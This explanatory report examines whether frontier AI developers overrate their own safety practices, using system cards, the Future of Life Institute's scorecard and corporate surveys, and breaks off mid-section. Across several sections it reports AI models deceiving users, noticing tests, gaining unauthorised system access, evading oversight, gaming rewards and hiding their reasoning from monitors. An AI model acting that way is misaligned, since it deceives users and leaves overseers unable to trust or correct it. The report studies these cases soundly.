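# Why AI developers may rate their own safety practices above their peers', and which outside checks correct it

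## What it means for a developer to overrate its own safety

A small number of companies, known in the field as developers or labs, train and release the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A developer's safety practices are what it does to find and limit harm from its models, such as testing, safeguards, security, internal governance and reporting. Its self-rating is its own or its staff's judgement of how good those practices are.

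Some developers have come close to claiming publicly that they lead the field in safety. OpenAI (2024), in a safety update for that year's AI Seoul Summit, called its models "industry-leading on both capabilities and safety". The trilogyai newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5* reported that Anthropic suspected the model, released in November 2025, was "the best-aligned frontier model by any developer". (An aligned model behaves as its makers intend, and a frontier model is one of the most capable.) For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic claimed a level of safety "as good as, or better than, any other frontier model". If several developers claim first place at the same time and on the same measure, at most one of them can be right.

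These claims are often worded so that more than one can be true. OpenAI's statement is about eighteen months older than Anthropic's, so both could have been true when made. "Industry-leading" can fit more than one company, and "as good as" allows a tie. The claims also concern different things. Anthropic wrote that it had run "the most comprehensive set of safety evaluations of any model" on Opus 4.6. That describes how thoroughly the company tested the model, and it would be true even if the results had been bad. The same announcement charts misaligned behaviour, such as deception and cooperation with misuse, only against earlier Claude models, and refers readers to a longer technical report for the comparison with other companies.

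### The developers and the documents they publish

OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Anthropic (2026) describes itself as "an AI safety and research company" in the announcement of its share offering. Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) makes Grok. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also train their own models. Most of what outsiders know about safety at these firms comes from two kinds of document that the firms write themselves.

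A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability and ties protections to them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and devise ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model, after strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions.

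The other document is the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model describing its tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers, among other things, the model's abilities in chemical and biological weapons and in automated AI research, and the risk of serious misalignment. It concludes that the model does not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. Cards vary widely in length and candour. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared Anthropic's 150 pages with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, and complained that both mention tests whose results the company does not publish. A long card is good evidence of disclosure but weaker evidence of good practice, since a careful company may publish little.

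In both documents, the developer chooses the thresholds, decides whether a result has crossed one, and writes the conclusion. A system card is therefore partly a record of tests and partly a self-rating, and a reader has to separate the test results from the developer's judgments about them.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Psychologists long used the word "overconfidence" for several different errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three of them. Overestimation is judging one's own performance to be better than it is against a fixed standard, as when a student believes she answered five quiz questions correctly but answered only three. Overplacement is judging one's own rank among peers to be higher than it is, as when a student guesses that she came first but half the class did better. Overprecision is being more certain than is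 warranted, whether the estimate is too high or too low.

A developer can overestimate its own safety without overplacing itself. Larch, an invented developer, has a safety framework with 20 commitments. It says that it keeps 18 of them and that none of its four rivals keeps as many. An inspector with full access to all five companies then finds that Larch keeps 12, while the rivals keep 10, 9, 7 and 4 of the same 20. Larch ranks first, as it said, so it has not overplaced itself, but it has overestimated itself by six commitments. Its claim to be the safest developer would be true, but would mislead a customer who took it to mean that Larch is safe.

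Conversely, a developer can describe its own conduct accurately but overstate its rank. Suppose Larch keeps 12 commitments, as it says it does, but claims to rank first when a rival keeps 15. An inspection of Larch alone would not reveal the error.

Overprecision takes more data to detect. Suppose Larch's safety staff say they are 90% sure that the company keeps between 17 and 19 commitments. The true figure is 12, far outside that range, but one miss proves little, because even well-calibrated staff would miss one time in ten. Many such judgements would show whether they miss more often than that. Moore and Healy report that when researchers ask people for 90% ranges, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Developers' claims such as "industry-leading" come with no range, so nobody can score them this way.

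Something like the first Larch case exists in practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes a scorecard that grades several developers on the same criteria. Its Summer 2026 edition ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, according to *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, has also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter from late 2026 which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The two are consistent because the scorecard compares Anthropic with its peers, while the letter judges it against a standard that its signatories think a company building such systems should meet.

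Psychological evidence gives another reason to separate rank from standard, because people often overrate themselves on one while underrating themselves on the other. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people overestimate their own performance yet believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their performance yet believe they did better than others. People routinely rate themselves below the median at juggling or riding a unicycle. In one experiment the paper cites, students facing a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student. Making advanced AI safe looks like a hard task, so if developers followed this pattern, they would overrate their own safeguards yet believe their rivals' were better. Public claims to lead the field do not fit that pattern. Developers may be judging themselves on the parts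 of the work they find easy, the claims may not simply report what the companies believe, or students may be a poor model for companies.

Evidence of one error is therefore not evidence of the other, though writers often treat it that way. Moore and Healy found that about 64% of the empirical studies labeled as overconfidence research measured overestimation, and about 5% measured overplacement. Researchers who study rank often use a separate term, the better-than-average effect, to describe the tendency of most people to rate themselves above the average peer.

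### Why most of a group can be above average

Most members of a group can be above average, because "average" usually means the mean, the total divided by the number of members. Suppose five developers keep 14, 13, 12, 11 and 0 of 20 commitments. The mean is 10, and four of the five could truthfully say they are above it, because the company that keeps none pulls the mean down. A single outstanding company has the reverse effect. If the scores are 20, 5, 5, 5 and 5, the mean is 8 and four developers fall below it.

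The median is the middle score when all the scores are put in order. In the first group it is 12, and only two developers score higher. At most half of any group can score above its median, so if four out of five developers say they are better than the median, at least two of them must be wrong, and we can know this without inspecting any of them. If the same four say they are better than average, they could all be right, and we would have to see the scores to find out.

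There are few AI developers and their safety practices may be very uneven, so one or two companies with hardly any published safety work would be enough to lift most of the others above the mean. A survey that asks staff to compare their employer with "the average developer" also lets them decide which companies belong in the group. Somebody who thinks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is making a harder comparison than somebody who counts every firm that has released a large model.

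### Three reasons for a high self-rating

A developer that rates its own safety practices highly may deserve the rating. If the rating is higher than outside evidence supports, the gap has three main explanations, which call for different remedies.

The first is sincere error, in which the people making the judgement believe it but have misread or underweighted what they could have known. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside examination of developers, notes that developers have limited ability to understand and anticipate the risks of their own systems and can fall into groupthink. A team that designed a test will also find it hard to notice what the test leaves out.

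The second is sound judgement based on partial information. Moore and Healy's theory starts from the observation that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. The less people know, the closer a sensible estimate stays to what they expected beforehand, so their estimates of others move less than their estimates of themselves. Suppose five developers each expect a typical company to keep 10 of 20 commitments. Each keeps 15 but can see only its own record, so each has reason to rank itself above the other four. They are in fact tied, so all five are wrong about their rank, though none has reasoned badly. The same ignorance can also lower a developer's rating of itself relative to its rivals, because the developer knows about its own near misses but seldom hears about theirs.

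The third is promotion, where the company picks the rating for its effect on an audience. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Anthropic does mention safety when it addresses investors. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its share sale, calls the company's legal form "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Warnings of danger may serve a purpose too. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the two companies stood to gain from saying that their own systems could endanger humanity. Still, a motive to promote is poor evidence that a claim is false, because Anthropic would have the same reason to advertise an excellent safety record. The statement's signatories also include founders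 of other AI companies, who have interests of their own.

In principle, one can distinguish promotion, partial information and error. If a developer's internal documents are more modest than its public statements, that suggests promotion. If the private and public ratings agree, one can check whether they change when the developer sees its rivals' evidence. A rating based on partial information should change, while one that stays the same despite good contrary evidence looks like error. Real cases will be mixed. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that the incentive to release a model can conflict with judgements about how much precaution is enough. That pressure could distort what people believe as well as what the company announces.

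### From a claim to a remedy

Judging a developer's rating of its own safety takes four steps, in order. An evaluator first records the claim's exact wording, date and subject, and whether it asserts a rank or the meeting of a standard. The evaluator then compares the claim with an outside rating of the same thing. If there is a gap, the last two steps are to diagnose its cause and choose a check that can correct it. The diagnosis matters because different causes need different checks. Publishing every developer's test results would help a company that had misjudged its rivals for lack of information, but would do little to change the beliefs of a company that already knew it was not first. A penalty for false statements may restrain a marketing department, but it cannot help a sincere safety team find what its tests have missed.

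Some of the material for the first two steps exists for frontier developers, in their public claims and their answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). In one question, the institute asks whether a written policy requires the company to notify outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own "unacceptable-risk" threshold, even if the company never releases the model. The answer is a useful self-report because a document could confirm it, but in giving it the company doesn't judge the quality of its practices or rank them against its peers'.

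There are also outside gradings, though they mostly cover what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks and gave Microsoft 25% on governance and Anthropic 49%. The paper suggests one possible reason large, established firms scored low: they have not written their existing governance experience into their frameworks. If so, the score understates their practices, and a Microsoft employee who rated the company above its grade might be right. The paper also notes that parts of risk analysis may need methods that do not yet exist. Overestimation can't be measured for those parts until there is a fixed standard.

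The largest gap is in matched data. Measuring overplacement properly would require several developers to rate themselves and each other on set criteria, and an outside body with access to unpublished evidence to grade them all on the same criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that without shared assessment, safety practices remain "difficult to compare across organizations". Evidence for the diagnosis is even scarcer, because public documents show what a developer says about itself but rarely what its staff believe. Most research on why people overrate themselves has studied students, drivers and quiz-takers, so applying it to an AI developer is an inference.

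## How developers and their staff rate themselves

Checking a developer's claim about its own safety starts with copying it exactly, because small differences in wording change what would make it true. Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4.5 at least three times when it released the model in November 2025. The introduction to the system card calls the model "likely the best-aligned frontier model in the AI industry to date". A few pages later, the card says the model's rate of misaligned behaviour "appears to be lower than any other recent frontier model". The launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, uses "we suspect" instead of "likely". "To date" covers every model ever released, while "recent" leaves out older ones. All three statements are hedged, and people repeating them can easily drop the hedge.

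A usable record of a self-rating includes the exact words, the speaker, the date, the aspect of safety being rated, the comparison group and the evidence offered. The table records six statements this way. One concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides deceptive instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.

| Speaker and date | Words | What is rated | Compared with | Evidence offered |
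|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | "industry-leading on both capabilities and safety" | Its models' safety, undefined | The industry | None in the sentence itself |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | "likely the best-aligned frontier model in the AI industry to date" | Behaviour of Claude Opus 4.5 | All frontier models so far | Automated tests of several developers' models |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model in the industry" | Resistance to one kind of attack | All other frontier models | A benchmark from the security company Gray Swan |
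| Anthropic, April 2026 | "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin" | Behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview | Its own earlier models | Pilot use, automated tests, outside testing |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | "more aligned behavior than models from other developers" | Behaviour of Claude Mythos 5 | Other developers' models | Tests of its behaviour |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Its most aligned model to date (a news report's paraphrase) | Behaviour of GPT-6 Astra | Its own earlier models | A simulation on internal coding tasks |

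All six statements are ratings of models. None covers a company's security, internal governance or reporting, which make up much of its safety practices. If a developer's security is weak, a thief could steal a well-behaved model and retrain it to behave badly.

Four of the statements compare a model with its rivals. The two that compare a model only with its developer's earlier models are much weaker claims, because every developer could truthfully make them at the same time.

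Anthropic and OpenAI made all six statements in the table, so it cannot show whether Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI rate themselves as highly. Anthropic's larger share does not show that it is more boastful than OpenAI, because a company that publishes long reports on every model gives readers more sentences to quote. Counting boasts would also favor companies that publish nothing.

Founding stories can imply a comparison too. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, so when Anthropic describes itself as a safety company, readers may well infer that its founders thought they could be more careful than OpenAI. But the description doesn't mention OpenAI or give a date, measure or evidence, so an evaluator can record it as a statement of purpose but can't score it as a claim to be safer than other developers.

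### The tests behind one comparative claim

Anthropic published results for rivals' models with its claim for Opus 4.5. It obtained them with Petri, a free testing toolkit it had built and released. In Petri, an "auditor" model starts from a short description of a worrying scenario, such as a user who wants help with a crime. It plays the user, writes the instructions the tested model receives, and invents tools and the results they return. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. Afterwards, other models read the transcript and score it.

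To compare models across companies, Anthropic ran the same 362 investigations on each model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as auditors. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored the transcripts, and Anthropic averaged their scores. It reported five measures: overall concerning behaviour, cooperation with misuse, deception of the user, sycophancy (flattering users or endorsing their bad ideas), and how often the model appeared to notice it was being tested. Opus 4.5 consistently scored best on the safety measures, and only two other Claude models came close.

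Using scorers from three companies was a sensible precaution, since a model might favour its own maker. A test of an earlier version of Opus 4.5 gave Anthropic some reason to worry about this. The auditor invented news reports that Anthropic had shut down its research into the inner workings of models amid a scandal, and the model left the reports out and gave the user a false summary of the field. Anthropic attributed this to training that had taught the model to ignore suspicious-looking search results, and saw no sign of a broader tendency to deceive.

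A larger problem remains despite the precaution, because Anthropic wrote the scenarios and decided what counted as concerning. A company that both trains a model and designs the test has probably worked hardest on the faults the test looks for, while its rivals may have worked on others. Anthropic also used an unfinished version of Petri and a preview of Opus 4.5. The preview seemed to notice that it was being tested somewhat more often than other developers' models did, though it showed clear signs of this in under 5% of transcripts. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of awareness and concluded that its behaviour would be only slightly worse without them. That work covered Claude models, so it doesn't settle how the awareness affected the comparison with rivals.

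The card also describes a bigger audit, with about 1,800 investigations per model and more than twenty measures. This audit doesn't support the claim about rank because it compares Claude models only with each other. A Claude model also did all the scoring.

The hedge in "likely the best-aligned" is justified. The results support the claim in a narrow sense, since Anthropic's model behaved better than the rivals it tested on scenarios that Anthropic chose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment after going through the card, though he relied largely on Anthropic's own evidence.

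### Better than before, and more dangerous

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it compared the model's performance with that of rival models, but its alignment with that of OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, the company said that Astra outperformed every rival, including Claude and Gemini. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions and to stay within the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

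Half as many flags could mean half as much misbehaviour, or that the monitoring caught less of it. eWeek noted that Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If the system that raised the flags relied on that reasoning, some of the improvement might come from misbehaviour it missed. An outside tester who didn't rely on the written reasoning could distinguish a real improvement from missed misbehaviour.

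A model can behave better than earlier ones and still be more dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model yet, with a "striking leap" in test scores. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card's alignment chapter, quotes the company's conclusions that this was its best-aligned model by a significant margin (the claim in the table) and that it probably also carries the "greatest alignment-related risk" of any Anthropic release so far.

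The two are compatible because risk depends on both how often a model takes harmful actions and how much harm each one does. Suppose an older model takes a seriously harmful action in 10 of every 10,000 tasks, at an average cost of $1,000, and its successor does so in 2 of every 10,000, at an average cost of $20,000. Harmful actions become less frequent, but the expected harm over 10,000 tasks rises from $10,000 to $40,000. The figures are invented, but they show why the best-aligned model may not be the safest. An evaluator who recorded only the favorable half of Anthropic's assessment would misrepresent the company.

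### What the companies admit

Both companies publish other unflattering statements about their work. In the card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic concluded that the model could not raise a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one, but added that this conclusion was "less clear" than it would like, partly because the company had a limited understanding of such programmes. In the same summary that put Mythos 5 ahead of other developers' models, Anthropic acknowledged that the model sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions". Anthropic also reported that a later model, Mythos 5.1, showed "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior" compared with one of its Opus models.

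Some admissions concern real events. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later said it planned to have METR, an organisation that tests AI models, carry out an independent review.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. On September 9, it expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests, warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The Next Web reported that OpenAI had already acknowledged in its launch material that the model sometimes tries to evade human oversight.

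Most of these admissions are about falling short of a standard, so they don't contradict the companies' boasts, which are mostly about ranking above their peers. The admissions do make it harder to accuse the companies of overrating themselves, at least on the points the companies concede. But a developer can report only the failures it has found, so even a frank system card may be incomplete, and readers can't tell from it how many failures the developer missed.

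### Employees who doubt their employers

A company's official statements may not match what its staff believe. Anthropic has published one small poll of employees, in the system card for Opus 4.5. It needed their opinion because its rules call for extra precautions once a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Opus 4.5 scored just high enough that Anthropic could not easily rule this out. It polled 18 employees, all among the heaviest users of the model for coding, and none thought the model could do the job.

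Their answer is useful because they are knowledgeable, but only 18 people were polled. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random from a large group of such users, up to about 15% of the group could plausibly believe the opposite, and a sample of 18 could still include none of them. The poll also asked about the model's ability rather than how careful the company was. The chief executive and another senior officer made the final decision.

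The strongest reported evidence against developers' self-praise is a news story, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. The sources said those models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Multiple employees of frontier companies also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

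Mills gives two technical reasons for the staff's concern. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but according to her sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people who monitor them. If so, a developer could be sincerely wrong about its own model, because the tests behind its self-rating would have become less reliable.

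Neither company rejected the concern outright. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Its alignment lead had already written in September, quoting an essay by the chief executive, that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Senior people at Anthropic have therefore publicly expressed concerns similar to those of the anonymous employees, which weakens the idea of a simple split between confident leaders and worried staff.

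The story is good evidence that the doubts exist at both companies and that more than one person has them, but it contains almost nothing on rank. Two dozen sources also cannot show how common the doubts are, because people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who are content, and some of the sources may not be employees.

### Surveys of companies that use AI

Surveys could show how common such opinions are, but the best-known ones cover companies that use AI, such as banks, car makers and hospitals. Most of these companies never have to decide whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. Their questions are also about "responsible AI", which includes fairness, privacy and accountability as well as safety.

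The most direct evidence of overrating comes from the consulting firm BCG, whose *Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity?* (2021) reported that 55% of organisations had overestimated their maturity. BCG surveyed senior executives at 1,034 organisations, each with at least 2,000 employees and $500 million in revenue. When asked how far their organisation had got with its responsible-AI programme, 2% said that it had made no progress, 11% that it had defined principles, 52% that it had partially implemented a programme and 35% that it had fully implemented one.

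To find the "actual" level, BCG asked the same respondents 21 more detailed questions, on subjects such as data governance, transparency and security. It then used a statistical method to group organisations with similar answers into four stages: lagging (14%), developing (34%), advanced (31%) and leading (21%). An organisation counted as overestimating itself if its overall answer was higher than its stage. Of those that claimed full implementation, 54% had overestimated themselves.

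BCG did not inspect the programmes, so the 55% measures disagreement between two self-reports from the same executive, one general and one detailed. Even without an inspection, it is clear that an executive who calls a programme complete and then reports that large parts of it are missing has made a mistake. If executives also exaggerated in their detailed answers, the true gap would be wider than the one BCG found.

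However, the 55% figure depends on how BCG defined overestimating. Of the 35% of organisations that claimed full implementation, 54% fell short, which is about 19% of the whole sample. The other 36 percentage points come from organisations that made a smaller claim, mostly that they had "partially implemented" a programme. If the four answers correspond in order to the four stages, an organisation that said "partially implemented" and was placed in the "developing" stage counts as overestimating, though many people would see no conflict between those descriptions. The 54% figure is safer to quote than the 55%, because missing pieces clearly contradict a claim of full implementation.

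BCG also has a commercial interest in the result. Its AI division, which ran the survey, builds AI systems for clients. BCG's article warns that organisations that wrongly think they have finished are unlikely to invest further, and a company that learns it is behind is a likely customer for advice. This gives BCG a reason to prefer strict cut-offs and a headline about overestimation, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

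EY, an accounting and consulting firm that sells similar services, surveyed 975 top executives in 21 countries, at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. It announced the survey in *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025). Overall, 63% of the executives thought they were well aligned with consumers in how they see and use AI. *How responsible AI can unlock your competitive edge* divides the executives by how far their companies had integrated AI, and the share was 71% where AI was already fully integrated and 51% where integration was still under way.

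EY compared the executives' concerns with those of 15,060 consumers in a separate survey. The less confident executives, whose companies were still integrating AI, were closer to consumers in how much they worried about privacy, security and reliability. EY suggests that executives with more experience of AI may trust their own controls more, or that some of them may not understand the technology as well as they think. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. It also measures whether executives know what consumers think, not whether their systems are safe, and an executive with excellent safeguards might have good reason to worry less than the public.

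Survey answers about a company depend heavily on who is asked. In EY's survey, chief executives were the least likely of seven kinds of executive to claim strong controls. Only 18% said their organisation had strong controls for fairness and bias, against an average of 33% across all the executives. EY describes chief executives as the least likely to "overstate" their controls, but nobody checked the controls, so the survey shows only that they claim less. At frontier developers, by contrast, Mills heard employees complain that executives underrate the danger. Both findings may be true, since EY did not survey ordinary employees.

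EY advises executives to address consumers' concerns and improve their practices, but also to make responsible AI a "centerpiece" of their brand. A company that followed only the branding advice would raise its public self-rating without changing its practices.

Detailed questions seem to produce more modest answers than general ones. For *State of AI trust in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed people with direct responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. It scored their answers on a four-level scale. The average was 2.3, and only about a third of organisations reached level three or higher on strategy, on governance or on controls for AI agents. Respondents also reported a gap between the risks they considered relevant and those they were actively reducing. Like BCG, McKinsey relied on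 what organisations reported about themselves, but it had no overall self-rating to compare with the scores, so the survey cannot show how many organisations overrate themselves.

McKinsey reports that the average rose from 2.0 the year before, but part of the change may come from the survey itself. *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the earlier round, which had more than 750 respondents and a four-part scale. The 2026 scale added a fifth part, on AI agents. McKinsey's finding about falling confidence is based on few answers. Only about 8% of organisations, or roughly 40 of the 500, reported an AI incident. Nearly 60% of those, about 24 organisations, rated their organisation's response as "satisfactory" or worse, though a "satisfactory" rating suggests little dissatisfaction.

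### Surveys of people who work on AI

Academic researchers have surveyed individuals rather than companies. For *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, recruited through a paid survey platform and online forums. The platform did not let the researchers select by job, so they filtered by industry, and some participants were not directly involved in building AI. The survey covered what participants knew about ethical principles and what they did to reduce risks.

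People in oversight roles, such as product managers, generally reported knowing more of the principles than software testers and security specialists did, except on data protection and privacy. Managers may know more, since writing guidelines and training staff is often their job. The researchers recorded the familiarity that participants reported, so managers may also be more willing to say they know the principles. A survey of a developer with many managers and few testers would probably produce different results from one with few managers and many testers.

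*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey about ten times larger. In the summer of 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed answers from 4,260 of them, or about 4.3%. The response rate they give, 7.6%, counts everyone who started the survey. Of the respondents analysed, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence as their greatest worry.

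This looks very different from the alarm that Mills reported. However, 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the other 23% in industry or government. They also answered more than two years before her story, when models were far weaker. The researchers also cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. If that holds at AI developers, the engineers who test a model should be less sure of its safety than the colleagues who describe it to the public. Mills's sources fit that pattern, but they are too few and too self-selected to confirm it.

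### A survey that could measure the comparison

None of these surveys asked employees of frontier developers to compare their employer with its rivals. Some developers have answered a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, but those official answers are about company policy and don't show what employees believe.

A suitable survey would specify the companies, the date and the part of safety, so that employees could not choose a comparison that favors their own company. One question might be: "On March 1, how well did each of these five companies protect its most capable model against theft? Rank all five, and give equal places where you see no difference." Another should measure the company against a standard, for example: "How many of the 20 commitments in its safety framework did your company keep last year?" An inspector could later check the second answer. Both questions need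 a "don't know" option and a follow-up on what the employee has seen firsthand.

The ranking would reveal overplacement even if nobody knew which company was best. With five companies, the true ranks must average 3. If employees at each company ranked their own employer second on average, those ranks would be one place too high on average. All five companies would have to take part, because if the one in last place refused, the other four could truthfully average 2.5.

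The survey could also help show why companies rate themselves above their rivals. Before employees answer, the organisers could show a random half of those at each company a summary of the rivals' published test results. If those employees ranked their own employer lower than colleagues who hadn't seen the summary, lack of information would explain part of the gap. If employees privately ranked their company third while its advertising put it first, the problem would instead be how the company promotes itself.

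Employees would answer honestly only if they believed that nobody could identify them, especially if they owned shares in the company that might lose value after bad results. An outside body should therefore run the survey. It could use work email addresses to confirm that respondents work at the company, then give each person a random code and keep no record of which address received which code. It should ask for few personal details beyond whether the person works on safety, and publish no figure for a group of fewer than ten. To draw a random sample, it would need a list of employees from the company. The company would then know who might be invited, but it must not be able to learn who replied.

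Random selection and persistent reminders matter more than the number of answers, because a survey that anyone could join would attract the angriest and most loyal employees. About 100 answers per company would be enough for a rough picture. If 70 of those 100 employees ranked their company first, the share among all its employees would probably be between 61% and 79%, provided that those who replied were similar to those who didn't. Getting 400 answers would halve that range.

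Even a perfect sample of current employees would be biased, because some chose their employer thinking it was the safest, and some who changed their minds have left. The organisers should therefore also invite people who left within the past two years. They should report separately on respondents who have worked at more than one of the five companies, since only they have seen two developers' safety practices from the inside.

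## How outside scorecards grade the developers

Outsiders know less about a developer than its employees do, but they can judge several companies by the same criteria. Four groups have published such scorecards. The Future of Life Institute grades a broad range of safety practices, and the non-profit SaferAI grades the wording of companies' safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on how well they guard against extreme risks. A group based at Stanford University measures how much companies disclose about their models.

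### From evidence to a letter grade

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff first chose nine companies, based on which developers had the most capable models on a public leaderboard on April 11. They also considered who was still investing in new models and made sure North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one entrant. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

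The staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators, each a question about one practice, such as whether independent experts could test a model before its release. Six indicators cover risk assessment, meaning a company's tests for dangerous abilities. Nine cover current harms, including results on published safety tests, privacy, military work and the company's record of serious incidents. Four follow SaferAI's outline for judging safety frameworks. Another four cover existential safety, meaning the plans and research for controlling future systems that might match or exceed human abilities. Four more cover governance and accountability, mostly the protection of whistleblowers. The last ten, on information sharing, cover how openly a company describes its models and how it lobbies on safety laws.

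The institute drew most of its evidence from public system cards, research papers, company policies, test results and news reports up to June 3, 2026. To fill gaps, it emailed the companies a 35-question survey on April 20. Nearly half the questions were about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral and SpaceXAI (xAI in the index) did not. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, so a company that ignores it loses credit.

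Seven outside reviewers graded the evidence. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer graded only the domains within their expertise and gave every company one letter per domain. The grading sheets describe what each letter requires, so in principle all nine companies could earn an A. The sheets don't assign weights to the indicators, so one reviewer may care mainly about a company's test results and another about the lawsuits against it.

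The institute converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers, averages them within each domain, then averages the six domains. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0, with about 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus. Suppose four reviewers give a company B, B-, C+ and C for governance. Those grades are worth 3.0, 2.7, 2.3 and 2.0, so the domain score is 2.5. If the company scores 2.0 in each of the other five domains, its overall score is 12.5 divided by 6, or about 2.08, which is a C.

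Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing. On average, an existential safety indicator counts two and a half times as much as an information sharing indicator.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
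|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| SpaceXAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
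| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Letter grades exaggerate some small differences. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02, though one passage of the institute's report gives it a C+. SpaceXAI missed a passing grade by 0.05. The numerical scores are safer to use than the letters, but the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to mean much.

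### Strong on disclosure, weak on plans

Companies did best at describing their work. Information sharing was the only domain that no company failed, and six of the nine got their highest mark there, counting ties. Only Anthropic published both the standing instructions it gives its chatbot and a description of how its models should behave.

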